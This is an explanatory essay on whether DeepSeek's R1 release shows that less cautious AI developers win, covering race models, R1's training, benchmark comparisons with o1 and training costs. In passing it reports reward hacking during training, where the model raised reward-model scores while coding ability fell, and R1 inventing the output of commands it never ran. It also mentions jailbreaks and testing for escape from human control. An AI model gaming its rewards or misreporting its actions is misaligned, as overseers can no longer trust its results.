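# DeepSeek's R1 release as a test of whether less cautious AI developers win

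## The claim, and what R1 would have to show

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in July 2023. It belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang co-founded in 2016, and grew out of the large computing infrastructure he built there. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model aimed at mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps to solve. DeepSeek (2025) announced performance "on par with" o1, the comparable model from the American company OpenAI, and let anyone download R1, alter it and sell products built on it.

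The release soon prompted an argument about safety. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that R1 proved Trump right to rescind President Biden's AI executive order. Sacks complained that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Two weeks later, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

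Remarks like these reflect a general belief, here called the cautious-loser claim, that a developer who spends more on safety tends to lose an AI race to one who spends less. Sacks's point was similar but not the same. He was attacking rules that a government imposes on its companies, while the cautious-loser claim is about what a developer does, whatever its reasons. A company can test its models for months when no rules require it, or do only the bare minimum under strict ones.

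### How developers build a model like R1

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Training such a model takes several rounds. The first and most expensive uses an enormous body of text to produce a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but has not yet learned to reason at length or follow instructions. R1's base model is DeepSeek-V3-Base. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes later rounds in which the developers gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right.

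DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation, and R1's licence lets outsiders do the same. DeepSeek released R1 and the smaller models with open weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further, including in ways the developer would not have allowed.

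### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave a simple mathematical account of why caution might cost a developer the lead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

*score = c − s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) offers a plain reading of that maximum, as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When *µ* is large, a team typically gives up only a small part of its score to be safe.

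A more capable team A therefore loses to team B when A's lead in safety is larger than its lead in capability. Here are three invented races with *µ* set at 2.

| Race | A's capability − safety | B's capability − safety | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, A careful | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | B |
| Close, A less careful | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | A |
| Wide capability gap | 1.9 − 1.0 = 0.9 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | A |

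In the close race, A loses to B because of its precautions, and it can prevent this only by cutting its safety below 0.3. In the race with the wide gap, A wins even though it takes every precaution and B takes none. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a developer with a capability lead of more than 1 wins whatever level of safety anyone chooses.

The safety levels in the table are arbitrary. Armstrong and colleagues wanted to know which levels teams would settle on if each responded as well as it could to the others (a Nash equilibrium). Those levels also depend on enmity (*e*), which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team is indifferent, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

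When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε/µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected benefit is *εse/µ*. The reduction also adds *ε/n* to the risk of disaster, from the cases where the team would have won anyway. The benefit equals the added risk when *s = µ/(en)*. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 0.5. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8.

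That result is grim, but the most capable team still wins, because all the teams have chosen the same safety. The most capable team also wins when each team knows only its own capability. Equilibrium safety is then *c/(en − e + 1)*, up to the ceiling of 1, so it rises with capability. For two teams at full enmity, safety is half of capability, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety of 0.4 and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team wins by 0.4 to 0.2 and is also more careful. When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins again, with a safety level that depends on its lead over the runner-up. A weaker team does not beat a stronger one by being reckless in any of these equilibria.

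So the race model supports the worry that competition makes everybody less safe, including the winner, which is different from the cautious-loser claim. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies matching each other's cuts to safety and all ending up investing less in it than they would like, in roughly the same relative positions as before. Much of the newer theory is also about the speed and safety of the whole field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh, who found that two firms can keep racing forever when the risk of a shared disaster is low but not when it is high.

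In the formula, a cautious team loses only if it is more careful than the competition rewards, perhaps from conviction or because its customers or government insist, and its capability lead is too small to make up for the extra caution. Both conditions are possible, but only evidence about OpenAI and DeepSeek can show whether they held in January 2025.

The formula also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new models every few months and several companies can prosper at once. It treats safety only as a disadvantage, though some customers may pay for it. And it represents everything a developer might do for safety as one number.

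### Five things that go by the name of safety work

In safety training, the developer changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining harmful requests or handling them safely, often using a second model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Users try to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers measure how well the training holds by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complies with. Safety training can also make a model less capable at other things, a loss called the safety tax.

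Testing before release is separate from training, since a developer can run tests without changing the model afterwards. Tests can measure attack success rates, and they can also include dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could materially help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or escape human control. These evaluations take time and specialist staff, and a developer that waits for the results may release later.

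A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and results. Writing one takes little work once the tests are done. But a company can test at length without publishing anything, or publish a long document about thin tests. The near absence of safety documentation at R1's launch is therefore fairly weak evidence about DeepSeek's testing.

Filters on the service run on the developer's servers, outside the model, and screen what users ask and what the model answers. DeepSeek calls its filter the risk control system. People who download R1 get the model without it.

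Restrictions on release determine who gets the model. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access through its own servers, or begin with a small group of testers. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control permanently, because nobody can recall copies that other people already have.

A developer can do one of these and skip another. A filter makes a service more expensive to run but doesn't change the model's abilities, safety training may reduce those abilities, and keeping the weights private limits how widely the model spreads. A company could also be careless about documentation without gaining any time on its rivals. The claim that "DeepSeek was less cautious" is therefore too vague to test until somebody specifies which kind of safety work DeepSeek did less of and how that could have helped it.

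### Four conditions

For R1 to support the cautious-loser claim, four statements have to be true:

1. DeepSeek was less cautious than its rivals.
2. DeepSeek won or gained something.
3. Its lack of caution caused part of that gain.
4. With more caution, the gain would have been smaller.

The list follows a distinction that social scientists draw when they study single events. In process tracing, the close examination of evidence from within one case, Mahoney separates three tasks: showing that an initial event happened, showing that a later outcome happened, and showing that the event caused the outcome. Evidence that both happened is not evidence that one caused the other. Sacks's post went from DeepSeek's success to the harm done by American rules without addressing cause.

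A claim that DeepSeek is less cautious has to specify which developer it is being compared with and on what kind of safety work. DeepSeek might look careless compared with a company that keeps its model weights private, but ordinary compared with others that release theirs.

DeepSeek's gain has to be defined just as carefully. According to Meyer, DeepSeek's innovations wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares on 27 January 2025. But that loss to American shareholders was not in itself a gain for DeepSeek, a private company with no publicly traded shares. DeepSeek could have gained users, revenue, reputation or technical standing, and being less cautious could have helped with one of these but not the others.

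Skimping on safety could have contributed to R1's success in only a few ways. It could have saved money, brought the release forward, spared the model a safety tax (the capability lost to safety training), or let DeepSeek release weights that a more careful company would have kept. Each of these would leave evidence to look for, but each also competes with more ordinary explanations, such as good engineering and a low price.

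Falling behind in a race may also make a developer less cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. A Safe move took a player one step forward. An Unsafe move took them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback for a player who went on to win or tie. Winners had on average played Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when Unsafe moves are faster by design. But players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. DeepSeek was chasing OpenAI, so any lack of caution on its part may have been a result of its position in the race.

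This evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment supported neither of its pre-registered hypotheses and the finding about position comes from exploratory analysis. The effect of being ahead after two Safe moves was significant in one of the two fullest statistical models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The opponent's last move predicted Unsafe play much more reliably.

The last condition differs from the one before it because it concerns the net effect. Suppose that some users chose R1 because it refused fewer requests than its rivals, while some businesses stayed away because they did not trust its safeguards. Lack of caution would then have caused part of the gain, but a more careful DeepSeek would have lost the first group and won over the second, and it might have come out level or ahead. The size of the effect also matters. If two more weeks of testing would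 have reduced DeepSeek's new users by one per cent, the condition would technically be met, but hardly anyone would call that a reason to skip the tests.

Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* would call each of the four conditions a "hoop test" for the claim about R1. Failing any one of them eliminates the claim, but passing one does not confirm it. The paper contrasts hoop tests with weaker evidence, a "straw in the wind", and stronger evidence, a "smoking gun". DeepSeek's launch announcement doesn't mention safety, which is a straw in the wind. An internal message in which managers cancelled a safety test to keep the January date would come close to a smoking gun for the condition about cause, though it would still leave open how much the earlier date was worth.

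### What a single case can show

Even if R1 met all four conditions, it would be only one case, and the cautious-loser claim is about how often careful and careless developers succeed. Suppose that one of twenty developers who skimp on safety succeeds, while two of five who spend heavily on it do. The careful developers have a much higher success rate, 40% against 5%, but an observer who hears only about the careless success will conclude the opposite. R1 became the standard example because it succeeded, and nobody cites the careless companies that failed.

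Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues against dismissing single cases, and says that whether a researcher can generalise from one depends on which case it is and how the researcher chose it. His example is a study by the sociologist John Goldthorpe and colleagues, who wanted to test the thesis that well-paid English workers were merging into the middle class. They studied Luton, a prosperous industrial town with high wages, because the thesis was most likely to hold there. They still found an independent working-class culture. If a thesis fails where conditions favour it most, it will probably fail elsewhere too.

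R1 is arguably to the claim that caution loses what Luton was to Goldthorpe and his colleagues, a case where the claim being tested is especially likely to hold. R1 was close to o1 in capability, and in the race formula differences in safety matter most when the capability gap is small. People who believe that caution loses also cite R1 themselves. If the evidence showed that DeepSeek's lack of caution did little for it, that would be reason to doubt the claim for other developers too. The comparison is imperfect because Goldthorpe and his colleagues chose Luton for its conditions before they knew what they would find, while commentators chose R1 after it had succeeded. We would learn less from a positive result, which would show that a less cautious developer can gain from its lack of caution but not how often that happens.

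More cases would help only if someone examined them in the same way. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes Sacks as writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." He was complaining about American bans on new data centres and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Kimi K3 is a second Chinese success with open weights, but whether it is also a second case of caution losing depends on how much safety work Moonshot did and how that work, or the lack of it, affected the result.

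## How R1 was trained and how close it came to OpenAI's o1

Whether DeepSeek won or gained anything depends first on how good R1 was. How DeepSeek built it also matters, because good engineering, rather than a lack of caution, could explain any success. Most of what outsiders know about the training comes from DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, whose revised version gives the settings and scores for each stage.

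### The base model

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network (here 37 billion parameters) to process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code.

Some of those web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding OpenAI's output in the last phase of this training.

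### R1-Zero and learning from checkable answers

Developers usually train a base model on many worked examples first, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, so it skipped this step for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

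The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a computer could check the answers. In mathematics, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against a set of tests. Answers that put the reasoning between the required markers earned a second reward of equal weight. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It also avoided using a trained model as the judge, because in long training runs a model tends to find and exploit flaws in such a judge (reward hacking).

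To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called the value model, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. It then compares the actual reward with the prediction. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, and its job is hard when the reasoning is long, since the model may abandon halfway through what it wrote at the start. GRPO does without a value model. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the rewards of the others. An answer with reward *r* gets the advantage

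*A = (r − mean) / standard deviation*

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group.

Suppose the model answers an algebra problem four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers also earn the format reward, every reward rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change.

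| Right answers out of four | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | no signal | no signal |

A rare correct answer therefore carries more weight in training than a common one. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

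For each answer, GRPO then maximises

*min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD*

averaged over the group. Here *ρ* is the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The clip keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so a right answer earns no further credit once it has become 1 + *ε* times as likely. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. In the first reinforcement stage of R1 proper, DeepSeek set *ε* at 10, which is very loose, since a right answer could become 11 times as likely before the clip took effect.

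When DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a smaller model, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO in accuracy, so GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less computing and tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four models that a developer must hold in memory when using PPO with human preferences: the model in training, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model. R1-Zero used fixed rules for its rewards and had no value model, so it needed only the model in training and the reference copy.

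DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and after about 8,000 steps it began to use the word "wait" much more often when it rechecked its work. DeepSeek called one such passage an "aha moment".

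That description probably overstates the role of reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and checked its own work. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The quality of the base model also affects the score. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning without worked examples to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model too, and it scored 47.0% on AIME, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1. Much of R1's ability thus seems to have come from the large base model that DeepSeek had already built.

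### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and built R1 in four steps.

DeepSeek began by fine-tuning the base model on what it calls cold-start data, a few thousand worked examples in a readable style. Most of these started as solutions sampled from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and legible, and had human annotators rewrite some of them in a conversational tone. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

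DeepSeek then ran a first stage of reinforcement learning, much like R1-Zero's but with an extra reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the output more readable.

In the third step, DeepSeek used the improved model to produce training data. It had the model answer a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct answers, which gave about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, many of them reused from the earlier chat model DeepSeek-V3. The total was 804,745 examples, almost half of them in mathematics. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on this collection.

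Training ended with a second stage of reinforcement learning, which lasted 1,700 steps. It combined the checkable problems with general requests, for which trained reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used those reward models only in the final 400 steps, because with longer use the model learned to get higher scores from them while its performance on programming problems fell.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each step:

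| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement stage | After 800,000 samples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
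| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The finished R1 is a much better product than R1-Zero, but it's worse at graduate-level science. The model trained on cold-start data scored almost ten points lower than R1-Zero in that area, and the later steps recovered only about half of the difference. The loss appeared when DeepSeek made the model's output readable, well before it used the safety reward model.

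### DeepSeek's comparison with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with o1-1217, the version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024. These were the scores on the ten tests for which it gave figures for both models:

| Test | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems (%) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
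| DROP, reasoning about long passages (score) | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Each model leads on five tests. R1's largest lead is 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 4.2 points on graduate-level science, 8.4 on code editing and 16.9 on factual questions. R1 had caught up with o1 in mathematics and contest programming but remained behind on those three skills. The Decoder, a news site about AI, wrote that R1 and R1-Zero both performed on par with o1 in benchmarks. This was wrong for R1-Zero, which was about 600 rating points below o1 on Codeforces in DeepSeek's own results.

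DeepSeek measured only the scores in R1's column. It copied o1's from OpenAI's official reports because its staff had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China. Scores depend on the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and, for software tasks, the program that feeds the model files and runs its code. The two companies are unlikely to have made all these choices in the same way, and the differences could easily produce a 0.3-point lead on SWE-bench Verified.

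R1's 0.6-point lead over o1 on AIME is no firmer. The competition has 30 problems, so the lead is less than a fifth of one problem. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports repeated runs of a smaller model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. With nothing changed between runs, its AIME 2024 score ranged from 56.7% to 80.0%, with a standard deviation of five to six points. DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, which removes most of this noise. But if R1 varied as much as the smaller model, its average would still be uncertain by about 0.7 points, which is more than its lead.

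R1 may have seen some of the test problems during training. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. The company admits that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may be contaminated.

### What independent tests found

Outside testers confirmed some of DeepSeek's scores and got lower results for others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran GPQA Diamond itself and got 71.7% for R1, against the 71.5% DeepSeek reported. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't grossly exaggerate its score, but the check had a standard error of 3.2 points, so it could only have detected inflation of more than about six points.

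The agreement is weaker for mathematics. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)* reproduces results from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. It lists R1 at 96.6% on MATH-500, close to DeepSeek's figure, but at 68.3% on AIME, more than 11 points below DeepSeek's. It also lists R1 at 68% on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. R1 cannot have memorised those problems, so the similar score suggests that memory contributed little to the AIME result. The gap from DeepSeek's figure more likely reflects differences in how the two tests were run. It doesn't show that o1 was ahead, since o1's score might also fall under the same conditions.

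DeepSeek's own figures also varied widely. According to The Decoder, when DeepSeek published an updated R1 in May 2025, its comparison table gave the January model a Codeforces rating of 1530, whereas the earlier paper gives it 2029. The updated model, which was better on nearly every test, got only 1930. It can hardly have been worse at programming contests, so DeepSeek must have changed how it calculated the rating. R1 looks roughly equal to o1, which was rated 2061, if the 2029 figure is used, but far behind if the 1530 figure is used.

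Comparisons are safer when the same tester scored both models. *SuperGPQA* (2025) tested R1 and o1-1217 on questions from 285 graduate disciplines and found that the lead changed from subject to subject. For example, R1 led by 56.2% to 53.3% on one set of questions, and o1 led by 64% to 62% on another. Artificial Analysis (2025) combined seven tests into an index on which o1 scored 62. It gave the May update of R1 a score of 68 and described the improvement over the January model as equal to the 8-point step from o1 to OpenAI's later model o3. That implies a score of about 60 for the January model, just below o1.

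Epoch AI's broader index, which also combines many tests, shows a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* lists the January R1 at 139. On the same index, o1 scores 142.7 and o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from September 2024, scores 136.6, so R1 is slightly closer to o1-mini than to o1.

The biggest gap appeared on tasks that did not resemble an exam. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gave R1 76 tasks that required it to plan, run commands and correct its mistakes. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) estimated that R1 had a 50% chance of completing a task that took a human expert 35 minutes. That was slightly better than o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, and much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which the American company Anthropic released in October 2024. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, the chat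 model built on the same base without R1's reasoning training, was 33 minutes, so the reinforcement learning that had greatly improved R1's mathematics added only two minutes.

METR also tested R1 on six machine learning research problems, each scored by how much the model improved a piece of code. R1 did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 and much worse than o1. With 16 hours per problem, R1 roughly matched what o1 achieved in one hour.

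These results may somewhat understate R1's abilities. METR spent less than a week adapting its software to R1, which at the time had no built-in way to call tools and sometimes invented the output of commands it had never run. METR thought that further training as an agent could improve R1 considerably, but DeepSeek had not yet done that training. DeepSeek's paper says it had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because the tests took so long to run. A customer who wanted an AI agent in January 2025 would have found R1 well short of the best available.

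### The tie on Chatbot Arena

R1 also did well in a test based on human preference. Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, which the site uses to turn votes into ratings, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths *a* and *b*:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))*

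People tend to prefer long and neatly formatted answers, so the site also offers a ranking with style control. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, calculates this ranking from how often a model wins after adjusting for differences between answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists.

On 24 January 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place in the style-controlled ranking with o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206. The same voters judged R1 and o1 under the same rules, which makes this a fairer comparison than DeepSeek's table. The result was early, though, and further votes could change it. Users also voted for the answer they liked, which may not be the correct one for a hard mathematical or factual question.

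The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena* describes how OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out before R1, took first place in every leaderboard category soon after its release, based on about 6,000 votes for OpenAI's new models.

### How far behind DeepSeek was

R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and 34 days after o1-1217, the version of o1 in DeepSeek's table.

How far R1 lagged behind OpenAI's models depends on the skill. In competition mathematics R1 equalled o1-1217, so DeepSeek was about a month behind. It may have been closer still to OpenAI's first release, since *Reasoning Revealed* reports that an earlier DeepSeek preview model beat o1-preview on AIME by 52.5% to 44.6%. The lag was longer in graduate-level science, where R1 roughly matched the four-month-old o1-preview, which Epoch AI measured at 70% on GPQA Diamond. R1 also performed at about the level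 of September 2024 on METR's autonomous tasks, and METR later found DeepSeek's mid-2025 models comparable with the leading models of late 2024.

Release dates probably make DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI look shorter than it was. A developer has a working model for some time before releasing it, and may spend part of that time on safety testing. If OpenAI held o1 back for tests and DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was ready, the time between the two releases would be shorter than the time between the two companies having working models. How much shorter would depend on how long each company spent testing.

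When R1 came out in January, it matched one of the best models that people could use, but OpenAI had already published results for a better one, o3. OpenAI did not release o3 to users until 16 April 2025.

So DeepSeek did not win in the race model's sense. R1 has a better claim to first place among downloadable models, since both models it tied with on Chatbot Arena were closed. These scores are now out of date, and Epoch AI's index ranks the January R1 135th. But they show that DeepSeek gained technical standing by nearly closing a gap that many people had thought was much wider.

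DeepSeek's catching up with OpenAI is easier to explain than overtaking it would have been. By releasing o1-preview, OpenAI had shown other developers that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek already had a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning method to try it with.

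## What R1 cost and where the savings came from

Saving money is one of the few ways a lack of caution could have helped DeepSeek, and R1 was famous for being cheap. Commentators have put its cost at $6 million, or even $300,000. Both numbers come from DeepSeek's accounts of its training, but each covers only part of what the company spent. To judge whether skimping on safety made R1 cheap, we need to know what the numbers include and what kept them low.

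### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek published the costs in two parts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the base model, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), so the full 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months. DeepSeek then used another 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer texts.

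The figures for R1 itself appeared in September 2025, in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek ran 512 H800 GPUs for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1. It used another 5,000 GPU-hours to produce the fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek calculated the dollar cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training of the base model | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
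| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | $5,860,000 |

The usually quoted total for V3, $5.576 million, also includes $10,000 for turning the base model into a chat model, a step R1 didn't go through.

The last three stages before the total add up to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, which is 5% of the whole. More than two thirds of the $294,000 went on the experimental R1-Zero. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives R1's cost as $300,000, though the article also includes the base model's cost of about $6 million. R1 could not have existed without that model, so the smaller figure is misleading on its own.

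An outside estimate suggests that the figure for the base model is about right. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 should need about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. It predicted a cost of $2.9 million, lower than DeepSeek's figure mainly because it assumed cheaper computing. DeepSeek mostly runs its own chips, so its price of $2 per GPU-hour is a convention, and another reasonable price could change the dollar figure by a factor of two.

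There is less outside evidence about R1's own training stages. The January 2025 version of the R1 paper gave no computing figures for them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, suspected that DeepSeek was hiding how many chips it had, because reinforcement learning on this scale takes a lot of computing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed the opposite that same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". The figures DeepSeek later published support Amodei's guess, but they are the company's own and count only the final runs.

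### What DeepSeek did not count

DeepSeek says its V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments with different designs, algorithms and data. The $294,000 doesn't include the reinforcement learning tests that DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, before it trained R1-Zero. The totals also leave out salaries, data collection and cleaning, and human annotation.

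Some of this uncounted work made the final runs cheap. Patel and colleagues say that a team spent several months developing DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, one of its main efficiency techniques. Failed attempts at the final V3 run are probably not a large hidden cost, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to restart from an earlier version of the model. A full account of the cost would still include abandoned ideas and earlier models.

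No outsider has seen DeepSeek's books, so estimates of its total spending start from its chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H800. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million, and were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on the chips alone. DeepSeek shares this equipment with High-Flyer, which also uses it for trading, so not all of the money went on AI research. The figures are also rough, and OODA Loop's summary of the same analysis put the server cost at about $1.3 billion.

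Amodei put the cost of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion. He took the number of chips from press reports and said he could not be certain it was true. If it is, DeepSeek trained V3 on about 4% of the chips it had access to.

V3's $5.6 million covers one successful training run, while the billions that American AI companies spend also cover research, staff, failed experiments and chips. Many people compared the two figures, which makes DeepSeek look several hundred times more efficient than it was. A fair comparison is between single runs. According to Amodei, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper. The gap between whole companies was smaller still by Amodei's guess, which was that the major American developers had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek.

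### Amodei's argument that the cost was on trend

A fivefold saving would still be impressive if the two companies had trained their models at the same time, but Anthropic trained Sonnet most of a year earlier. Amodei estimated that better algorithms, hardware and engineering reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about 4 each year. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, in November and December 2024, a model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less. Amodei also judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again. Taking the upper end of his range,

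*expected cost of V3 = cost of Sonnet / (4 × 2)*

so V3 could be eight times cheaper than Sonnet without beating the trend. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

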